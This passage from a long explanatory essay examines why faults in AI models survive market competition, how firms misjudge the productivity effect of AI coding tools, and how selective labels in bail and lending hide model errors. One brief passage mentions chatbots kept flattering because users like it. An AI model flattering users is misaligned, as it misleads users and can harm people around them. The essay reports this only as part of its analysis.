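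| Growth disadvantage per year | Years to fall from half the market to a tenth | Market share after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 110 | 49% |
| 5% | 44 | 48% |
| 20% | 11 | 40% |
| 50% | 4.4 | 27% |

A fairly expensive fault can lower a firm's annual growth by only 2 percentage points. Suppose a firm has $100 million of capital and $200 million of revenue, and reinvests its entire $10 million profit. A fault that costs 1 percent of revenue reduces that profit to $8 million, so the firm grows by about 8 percent a year instead of 10. It would take about a century for competition to make such firms rare, but suppliers often replace AI models within a couple of years. Whether the fault survives therefore depends much more on what the supplier changes in the next version than on competition between firms.

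Luck can also make small disadvantages hard to see. If each firm's growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year, a firm with a 2 percent disadvantage will still have outgrown an otherwise identical competitor after ten years in about 41 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for a firm with a 20 percent disadvantage.

Alchian recognised that firms can copy successful competitors, which can spread a good rule before any firm goes bankrupt. But a firm's results have many causes, so managers may not know which of its practices to copy.

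### Employers that discriminated

The sociologist Devah Pager tested Becker's prediction directly in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016), which followed up on employers from a 2004 experiment in New York City. In that experiment, teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, applied in person for the same jobs with matched, fictitious résumés. White applicants received a callback or job offer in 31 percent of cases, Latino applicants in 25 percent and black applicants in 15 percent.

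Pager found 139 of the employers in a business database and checked which still existed in 2010. Of the 33 that had shown evidence of discriminating against black applicants, 36 percent had closed, compared with 17 percent of the other 106. The difference remained after Pager accounted for the employers' size, sales and industry.

These percentages correspond to only 12 closures in one group and 18 in the other, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.2 to 6.7. One team's visit is also a crude test of whether an employer discriminates, since chance can affect who gets a callback. Pager also cautioned that discrimination may not have caused the closures. Managers who hire on a gut feeling may also make poor financial decisions, so discrimination could simply be a sign of bad management.

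Even if discrimination caused the whole difference, the market removed discriminating employers slowly. Closures reduced their number by about 4.4 percent a year relative to other employers. At that rate, they would take around 50 years to fall from half of all employers to a tenth, ignoring growth and new businesses. Pager chose a period that included the 2008 financial crisis because recessions are hard on inefficient firms. Discriminating employers made up 24 percent of the sample in 2004 and still 19 percent of the survivors.

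A study of sex discrimination by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske (2002), which Pager describes, found that manufacturing plants that employed more women were more profitable, especially where the plant had market power. That fits Becker's theory, because a plant with little competition can pass over productive women and stay in business, so those that hire them gain more. But plants with more women did not grow faster or change owners less often over five years. Pager points out that this may have been too short to see an effect. With a disadvantage of 2 percent a year, the odds would have fallen by less than a tenth in that time.

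### When every firm buys the same model

Human prejudice varies from one employer to the next, which gives competition something to work on. Software can remove that variation. If a share *p* of the market uses a faulty model, the formula for the odds implies that the share changes each year at the rate

−*s* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The share of the market using a faulty model falls fastest when it is 50 percent and does not fall at all when it is 100 percent. At 99 percent, it falls about 25 times more slowly than at 50 percent. If the model puts its users at a yearly disadvantage of *s*, their share would take 4.6 / *s* years to fall from 99 to 50 percent, which is 230 years at a 2 percent disadvantage and 23 years at 20 percent. If every large employer bought the same biased hiring model, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, and they could pass much of the cost on to their customers.

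Buying from several suppliers helps only to the extent that their models make different mistakes. Suppose a fault lowers a firm's growth by 5 percentage points a year, but the competing model has the same fault in four cases out of five. Firms using the two models then differ in growth by only 1 percentage point a year, and the worse model's share would take 220 years to fall from half the market to a tenth. The coding agents all failed to secure the same 56 percent of tasks, which suggests the overlap could be large.

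When competitors use the same model, they also lose the comparison that could reveal its faults. Redfin's lower offers are evidence that a buyer could have anticipated the slowdown. If Redfin and Zillow had both bought their forecasts from the same company and followed them, both would probably have overpaid, and they could more easily have blamed the market. Large losses would still have forced them to stop buying, because a business that loses enough money closes regardless of how its competitors are doing, but a fault that only lowers everyone's profits doesn't force anyone to stop.

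A single supplier has the advantage that it can pool its customers' outcomes and find a fault that no customer could detect alone, though it needs a reason to look.

### Harm to people outside the firm

In the formula, *s* includes only harm that slows the firm's own growth. If a faulty model does great harm to other people but none to the firm using it, *s* is zero and the model keeps its market share indefinitely. If the harm saves the firm money, *s* is negative and competition spreads the model. A model that lets firms grow 20 percent a year faster by harming other people would rise from a tenth of the market to half in 11 years.

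Zillow made both kinds of error, overpaying for some homes and underpaying for others. Overpaying cost Zillow money and benefited the seller, while underpaying raised Zillow's profit at the seller's expense. Owners could protect themselves by getting another offer, but only if they suspected the first was low. Competition therefore put much more pressure on Zillow to stop overpaying than to find the owners it had underpaid.

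Competition sometimes rewards an error because customers like it. A company that made its chatbot less flattering could lose users to a competitor that did not, even though some of the harm from flattery may fall on the users' partners and friends.

Laws and courts can make a firm pay for harm to other people, which puts it at a disadvantage against its competitors. But someone first has to detect the harm, prove it and trace it to the firm. Zillow's shareholders had public accounts, a falling share price and lawyers, and they still waited five years for a settlement. A person whom a model has wrongly turned down may not know a model was involved.

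## AI in software teams: learning from results that have many causes

Zillow knew how much money it had lost on houses, but its managers and investors disagreed about why. It could close the business without settling the argument, but a company that wants to keep a new tool and correct its faults has to know which results the tool caused. Software companies that use AI programming tools face this problem. Automated tests show within seconds whether a program works, but a team's results over a quarter also depend on its staff, its customers, the state of its older code and whatever else changed during that time.

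### Superstitious learning

People draw lessons even from results that have many causes. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but misunderstand how their actions are linked to the outcomes.

The risk is greatest when results hardly depend on what an organisation does. In very good times almost any method succeeds, so a firm commits to whatever it happened to try early on. In very bad times every method fails, so the firm keeps replacing methods that may have been sound. A software company that adopts an AI assistant during a boom may therefore credit the assistant with its growth, while a similar company that adopts one during a slump may give it up.

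Targets can have the same effect. If a firm keeps resetting its target to match its latest result, whether it beats the next one depends largely on chance. People also interpret results to suit themselves. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse.

### The arithmetic of credit assignment

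When many decisions lead to one result, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem, a name that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. A chess player who loses after forty moves knows the result but not which move was the mistake. A model in training can attempt the same task thousands of times, which gradually separates the helpful steps from the harmless ones, whereas a company goes through each quarter only once.

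Suppose a company changes how its programmers use AI, and the change adds 2 percent to quarterly results. For other reasons, those results vary with a standard deviation of 10 percent. To compare quarters with and without the change, the number of quarters the company needs in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* / *δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the effect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the company an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Here *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392 quarters, or 98 years with the change and another 98 without it.

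Managers usually decide after a few quarters. The table shows what they would see, assuming that each quarter's result is independent of the others.

| Quarters in each group | Chance that results look better with the change | Chance of a statistically significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 5% |
| 8 | 66% | 7% |
| 40 | 81% | 15% |
| 392 | 99.7% | 80% |

A change that did nothing would look better half the time, so comparing one quarter with the next is hardly more informative than tossing a coin. Even after two years without the change and two years with it, a helpful change would seem harmful in about a third of cases. A difference would have to reach nearly 10 percent to count as significant. A company that found a significant difference would overestimate the effect about fivefold or more or, roughly one time in eight, conclude that a helpful change was harmful.

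If an AI model were biased toward recommending overly complicated designs, and this lowered results by 2 percent, the company would need just as long to notice. If the company had also hired new managers and changed its prices when it adopted the model, more quarters of data would not help, because the data would show only the combined effect.

### Developers who felt faster

Researchers can isolate one cause by deciding at random when people use a tool. METR ran an early experiment of this kind in the first half of 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for.

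*IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, summarises a trial of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. After completing 246 tasks, they believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

These developers could see at once whether their code worked, but they were still wrong about whether the tool was helping. This is likely because a developer who finished a task in two hours with AI could not see how long it would have taken without it.

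The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In a second study, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) observed 57 developers, including ten from the original group. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time and the new recruits 4 percent less. These estimates were in the opposite direction from the first trial's, but both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

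METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

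In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone the same task and varied the model instead. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on that task, but it doesn't show how either model compares with working unaided.

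People estimate much larger gains from AI than most studies have measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be accurate, since a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

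### Pull requests, releases and users

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer had merged, or accepted, per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there over 28 months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

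Output barely changed when the company announced the target, although an executive could easily conclude that the target had worked. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when each started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of 1.46 times to AI. Two other statistical methods put it at 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither clearly distinguishable from no effect, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Even with such detailed records, it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused.

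The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Code review came under strain as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring about obvious faults but not about security holes.

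Other data are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI for 22,000 developers. In those figures, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster than individual output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes, and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times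 as many releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not increase in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production in which code *C* and human effort *H* carry equal weight, a formula with that elasticity is

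output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and adding more code beyond that makes almost no difference. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms, where AI agents led to longer reviews and more requests for revisions.

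A poorly chosen measure can also hide a benefit. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. But more than 90 percent were merged within a week anyway, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the developer who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval. The title's conclusion is therefore stronger than the evidence. A better model could have saved these developers hours or produced better software without changing the share merged within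 a week.

| Measure | Result | Lesson a manager might draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' impressions in METR's 2025 trial | 20% faster with AI | Buy the tool |
| Recorded time in the same trial | 19% longer with AI | Cancel it |
| Pull requests per developer (He and colleagues) | 2.09 times as many | The target worked |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed (He and colleagues) | Down from 89% to 68% | Hire more reviewers |
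| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | Up 180% | AI nearly triples output |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | Up 30% | AI helps moderately |
| Total use of new apps (Demirer and colleagues) | No increase | Customers have gained little |
| Merge rate with Fable 5 (Hua) | No clear change | Keep the older model |
| Time to match an older model's result (METR) | 1.8 times as fast | Upgrade at once |

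The measures available soonest also tend to show the largest gains from AI. A company can count commits every day, but it has to wait weeks or months for releases and even longer to learn whether anyone uses them. If it relies on the quickest feedback, it will probably overestimate how much AI contributes to its final product.

### Dividing the credit for faster research

People sometimes agree on an outcome and its causes but disagree about how much each cause contributed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*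 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, and that computing power deserves some of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

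labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress also doubles, an increase of 100 percent. Doubling labour alone would raise it by 46 percent, and doubling computing power alone by 37 percent. The remaining 17 percentage points exist only because the two increased together, so no measurement can show which of them caused that part of the increase. If the company bought the computers only because AI had made its researchers more productive, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase.

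### AI advice in public policy

Governments get far fewer results than companies do. A country that learned only once every four years how a policy had worked would need 1,568 years to collect 392 results. By the time one result arrived, the economy, the government and the policy might all have changed.

When he was the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. Its answer included limited awareness, regulatory concerns and a lack of government support. *New Scientist* obtained his ChatGPT records through a freedom of information request and published them in March 2025. Kyle's department said he did not use the tool as a substitute for officials' advice.

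The records show that a minister asked a chatbot for policy analysis, but not that its answer was wrong or influenced any policy, so the possible effects of such advice can only be inferred. A chatbot might, for example, overstate the importance of awareness and understate cost, and a government might respond with an information campaign. AI adoption would probably rise anyway as the products improved, and ministers could credit the campaign. If adoption stalled instead, supporters could say the campaign had been too small. Levitt and March observe that advocates of a policy tend to interpret failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. Neither outcome would give anyone a reason to question the original advice.

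The error would be even harder to trace if officials also used AI to draft and evaluate the campaign. The same mistaken assumption about awareness could enter at all three stages, and the evaluation might measure how many businesses had heard of AI rather than how many could afford it.

Governments would have more results to learn from if they included those of other countries, but Levitt and March warn that pooling experience helps less when the experiences are not independent. Some of what an organisation learns from others may be its own earlier beliefs repeated back to it. Governments that consult the same few models could easily mistake agreement with one another for independent confirmation.

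### Comparisons that restore attribution

Well-designed comparisons can solve much of the problem. The company in the example needs 392 quarters in each group only if it studies itself as a whole. If it had 784 similar teams whose results varied independently by 10 percent, it could give half of them the new way of working and have its answer after one quarter. A recession or a new product would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. If teams' past results had a correlation of 0.9 with their later ones, adjusting for past results would reduce the requirement to about 75 teams per group.

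Companies that cannot assign tools at random can use staggered adoption, as He and colleagues did. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If the company's target had led everyone to submit 10 percent more pull requests, the subtraction would have removed that increase. The method assumes that both groups' output would have followed the same trend if nobody's AI use had changed. It overstates AI's effect if the keenest developers start using AI and working longer hours in the same month, though He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

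Governments can stagger policies too. When Mexico introduced its Progresa cash payments for poor families in the late 1990s, it started in 320 randomly chosen villages and made 186 others wait, so researchers could compare them. An information campaign for businesses could begin in some regions before others. A treaty or a change in interest rates applies to the whole country at once, so researchers can't make this kind of comparison.

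The chance to compare developers who use AI with those who don't can also disappear. After the last model release that He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI. Automated code review had reached everyone at about the same time, so their method could not measure its effect. Companies and governments therefore need to plan a comparison before they give everyone an AI tool.

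Even a perfect comparison of working with and without AI would measure only the tool's overall effect, and a useful tool can still give biased advice. To measure a suspected bias, a company could give some teams the current model and others a version with the bias corrected, much as METR compared two models on one task. This would work even if nobody were willing to work without AI, but someone would have to suspect the bias first.

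## Bail and lending: outcomes seen only for people who were released or approved

METR could compare work with and without AI because it saw how long both kinds of task took. A bank cannot make that kind of comparison for applicants it refuses, because someone who never received a loan cannot repay it or default on it. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. The outcomes are clear when they exist, and a missed payment or court date often comes within months, but the bank and the judge see them only for people they approved or released.

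Researchers call such records selective labels, meaning data that include the outcome only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the problem as

*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

In lending, *Y*\* is what the applicant would do with a loan, *Z* is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses, and *Y* is what the lender records. When *Z* is 0, *Y* is the same regardless of *Y*\*.

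### A wrong model with perfect records

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. The lender's model correctly predicts 10 percent for 800 of them but wrongly predicts 30 percent for the other 200. The lender refuses anyone above 20 percent, so it approves only the 800. About 80 of them default, which matches the prediction, so the model looks well calibrated in the lender's records even though it is wrong about a fifth of the applicants.

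From these records alone, the default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be from 8 percent, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 28 percent, if all of them would have. Waiting longer or lending to more people like the 800 approved applicants would not narrow that range.

The lender can easily find the opposite mistake. If the model predicted a 10 percent default rate for 200 people whose true rate was 30 percent, the lender would approve them and see about 60 defaults instead of the predicted 20. Outcome feedback therefore corrects the model when it is too optimistic about a group, but not when it is so pessimistic that the lender refuses everyone in it. Even if the original errors were random, correcting only the optimistic ones would leave a bias towards refusal.

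The error doesn't show up in the lender's accounts either. Suppose the lender earns £250 on each loan that is repaid and loses £1,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a 20 percent default rate. A loan with a 10 percent risk of default then earns £125 on average. The lender makes £100,000 on the 800 loans and misses another £25,000 by refusing the 200 applicants. Its accounts don't record the missing £25,000, whereas Zillow had unsold houses that it could value.

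Retraining does not necessarily solve the problem. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021), a presentation by Dennis Wei of IBM Research, describes the most common approach as accepting people whose predicted outcome passes a threshold and updating the model only on those accepted. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows that if a lender values future profits less than present ones, its best policy is to lend generously while it knows little about a group and stop if the results are bad enough. Its estimate of the group then stays fixed, even if the early borrowers were unrepresentative, so the best policy can leave an error uncorrected.

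### Judges and a model in New York

Over 60 percent of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools to inform pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). With or without such tools, judges can learn of a mistake only when someone they released misses court or commits a crime.

Seeing outcomes only for released defendants affects judges' incentives as well as what they learn. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges fearing visible mistakes, such as a violent rearrest, and using the recommendation to protect their reputations.

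New York City judges are supposed to base pretrial decisions on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether a machine-learning model could predict failure to appear better than the judges did, using the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013.

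In one simulation, following the model's ranking of defendants either reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This matters because judges may also care about things like violence or racial inequity, and might not consider a model that only reduced missed court dates an improvement.

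The simulation had no outcomes for people whom judges had jailed but the model would release, so the researchers estimated them from released defendants with similar records. That is reasonable if the records contain everything relevant that the judge knew. But a judge might also have noticed how a defendant behaved in court or whether relatives had come to offer support, and jailed the defendants who seemed least reliable. In that case, the jailed defendants would be riskier than released defendants who look the same in the data.

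A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those fail to appear. The model would jail 100 of the released defendants, 45 of whom failed to appear, and release 100 others. If 19 of the newly released defendants fail to appear, as similar people did, the total falls to 79, a reduction of about 25 percent. If they are twice as risky as they look, 38 fail to appear and the reduction is only 7 percent. If 45 fail to appear, there is no reduction. Unrecorded information would have to make a very large difference to cancel the whole benefit, but a moderate difference could remove much of it.

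Other evidence suggests that judges make correctable mistakes. According to Courthouse News, Ashesh Rambachan has estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Experience on the bench had evidently not removed those errors.

A better ranking does not guarantee better decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately on past data and still fail to improve outcomes, partly because the people who use it may ignore its recommendations. The gains in the New York simulation were calculated as if judges followed the model every time.

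### Contraction

Researchers can use differences between judges to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records contain outcomes for many people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences to check their results. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and several of the same researchers, turned the approach into a general method called contraction.

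Imagine that the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 fail to appear. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 800, and 110 fail to appear. To compare the model with the stricter judge, researchers take these steps:

1. Start with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes.
2. Have the model rank them by risk.
3. Treat the 100 riskiest as if they had been jailed, which leaves 800 released.
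4. Count how many of the remaining 800 failed to appear.

If 45 of the 100 riskiest failed to appear, jailing them leaves 90 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 110. The model's choices therefore prevent more failures with the same 100 extra jail places. The calculation uses only outcomes that happened, so the researchers never have to guess what any jailed person would have done, and it doesn't matter what the lenient judge noticed about the defendants.

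Contraction needs judges who differ in leniency and receive similar cases, and its estimates are imprecise if the most lenient judge handled few cases. It can only show whom to jail next as a court becomes stricter than that judge, so it cannot show whether the 100 people the judge jailed should have gone free. If every judge wrongly jails the same kind of defendant, contraction will not reveal it.

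That limitation becomes more serious when a model makes the decisions. If every loan officer follows one model with one cut-off, they all refuse the same 200 applicants, and nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

### How biased decisions can reverse a bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proved that, with selective labels, training a model on more prejudiced decisions can make it more favourable to the group facing the prejudice, although people often assume that the model must inherit the bias. The paper's first example is police searches. Officers search people who seem likely to be carrying contraband, partly because of behaviour that nobody records. A model trained on those searches will overestimate how many people carry contraband, because its data cover only people whose behaviour looked suspicious. But if officers are so prejudiced that they search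 every black pedestrian, the data also include black pedestrians whose behaviour didn't look suspicious. The model then stops overestimating for black pedestrians but still does so for white pedestrians.

The same thing can happen when prejudice leads to fewer outcomes instead of more. For example, two groups of loan applicants, A and B, might look identical in the lender's data. In each group, a third have a 95 percent chance of repaying, a third 85 percent and a third 75 percent. Loan officers learn each applicant's chance in an interview but don't record it. They approve applicants from group A who have at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, but require at least 90 percent from group B. Group A's borrowers therefore repay 90 percent of the time on average and group B's 95 percent, although both groups would repay 85 percent of the time if everyone received a loan.

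What a model learns from this depends on what its developer asks it to predict.

| What the model predicts | Records used | Group A | Group B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a borrower repays | Approved applicants | 90% | 95% | Favours B |
| Whether the loan officer approves | All applicants | 67% | 33% | Favours A |
| Whether the applicant is approved and repays | All applicants | 60% | 32% | Favours A |

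If a lender used the model in the first row and required a 92 percent chance of repayment, it would approve everyone in group B and nobody in group A. The models in the other two rows inherit the loan officers' bias. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly train models to predict human decisions, as in the second row. In the third row, the developer has counted every refused applicant as a failure to repay, a shortcut that Rambachan and Roth say is common in some medical applications.

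Bias reversal requires that outcomes be available only for people the decision-maker selected. The decision-maker must judge risk without bias but hold one group to a different standard, as an employer with a taste for discrimination does in Becker's theory, and must use relevant information that is missing from the data. Random errors in judging risk need not change the result, but stereotypes might, because they bias that judgment. The outcomes must also be accurate. If police plant evidence on black pedestrians, a model trained on the results of searches can learn from the false evidence.

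Removing group membership from the model's inputs makes the result harder to predict. The removal changes nothing if other data, such as an address, reveal the group exactly, but if they reveal it imperfectly, the effect can be in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records, which contain more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted searches to create artificial datasets in which 80 to 95 percent of the searches were of black pedestrians. They also left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the model inputs. As the simulated bias increased, a model that predicted contraband put fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or a search that found contraband, put more of them there. This confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data, but the researchers simulated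 the differences in bias.

The theorem also compares models trained on more and less biased decisions, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is fair. Estimates from New York bail data suggest that a sophisticated model can discriminate against black defendants even when race is not one of its inputs.

Reversing the bias is not a reliable correction, because the model's error grows. In the lending example, the model overestimates repayment by 5 percentage points for group A and 10 for group B. But a lender that approved everyone in group B would soon see 15 percent default instead of the predicted 5, and could retrain the model. An inherited bias against group B is harder to discover, because the lender refuses applicants and doesn't see whether they would have repaid.

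The three conditions also suggest that reversal happens mainly with the first model that replaces human decision-makers. A model that makes decisions by itself uses only recorded information, so the condition about missing information no longer holds. The next model may then have no outcomes for some kinds of applicant, as with the 200 in the first example.

### What several decision-makers can reveal

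Lenders that have used several loan officers can learn more from old records. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) treat the assignment of officers as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets a loan but is unrelated to whether they would repay it. This works if officers differ in leniency and the lender assigns applicants to them at random, at least among applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

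Suppose each of two officers sees 100 applicants who look alike in the data. Their records limit what the default rate for all such applicants could be.

| Loan officer | Approved | Defaulted | Lowest possible default rate | Highest possible default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 60 | 4 | 4% | 44% |
| Lenient | 90 | 8 | 8% | 18% |

The lowest rate assumes that every refused applicant would have repaid, and the highest assumes that every one would have defaulted. Because both officers saw similar applicants, the true rate must lie within both ranges, so it is between 8 and 18 percent. The range can't be wider than the share of applicants the more lenient officer refused, which here is 10 percent. If both officers had refused everyone, the range would be 0 to 100 percent.

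Getting a single number requires a stronger assumption. The lenient officer approved 30 more people than the strict one and had 4 more defaults, so about 13 percent of the extra borrowers defaulted. That is also the rate for all applicants if the extra borrowers are typical, but they probably aren't if officers approve the safest people first. Chen and colleagues show that the exact calculation is correct only under an assumption of this kind, which they consider too strong for many real cases. When the assumption fails, they train a model to keep its worst-case error low across the possible range.

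Chen and colleagues tested this approach on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the loans these officers would have refused, and compared several ways of training a model. The standard correction, which adjusts for recorded differences between approved and refused applicants, did about as well as making no correction. The range-based method did better, and its advantage grew as unrecorded information influenced approvals more. It even beat the exact method in simulations where that method's assumption was true, perhaps because a range is easier to estimate reliably.

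A real lender had approved all 10,459 applicants in the test, so the data had no outcomes for people that lender refused. The experiment shows that the method can recover outcomes the researchers hid, but people the lender refused may differ more from approved applicants than the group with hidden outcomes did.

### When old records prove that a model can be improved

A regulator may need to know only whether a better model exists, not exactly how accurate the current one is. US employment law, for example, can require an employer to replace a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the business as well and exclude fewer people from a protected group. Liu, Molinari and Velez study whether a better model exists using a fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between errors in two groups and the disparity between them. A model is on the frontier if no alternative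 improves one of these without making another worse.

For yes-or-no outcomes, their test fills in each missing outcome in the way that most favours the current model. If the model would refuse someone, the test counts that person as a defaulter. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups, without a wider gap in approval rates, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes were. The method can also construct such an alternative whenever the current model fails the test.

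How much the records can prove depends on how many outcomes are missing. Suppose a new model would refuse every applicant of a certain type, but human officers had approved 80 out of 100 of them and 76 repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, approving all 100 would lead to 24 mistakes and refusing them all would lead to 76, so refusing them all is the less accurate rule. Now suppose officers had approved only 50 and 47 had repaid. If the other 50 would all have defaulted, approving everyone would lead to 53 mistakes and refusing everyone to 47. The records would then not show which rule is more accurate, even though 94 percent of the borrowers repaid.

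The test can't help the 200 refused applicants in the first example, because assuming that they would all have defaulted makes the lender's decision look correct. Liu, Molinari and Velez exclude such cases by assuming that the records contain both good and bad outcomes for every type of person. To locate the frontier exactly, they must also assume that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption that a judge's private observations would violate. Their October 2026 draft develops the theory, and software and applications to real data are still in progress.

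All of these repairs work only if an earlier decision-maker said yes. If nobody did, a lender needs to collect new outcomes, for example by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse.

### Bias that appears only in long-run profit

A lender may judge refused applicants by the wrong outcome even if it can estimate what they would have done with a loan. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), by Will Dobbie, Andres Liberman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikram Pathania, studies whether loan examiners at a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom held some groups to a higher standard. The examiners received applicants more or less at random.

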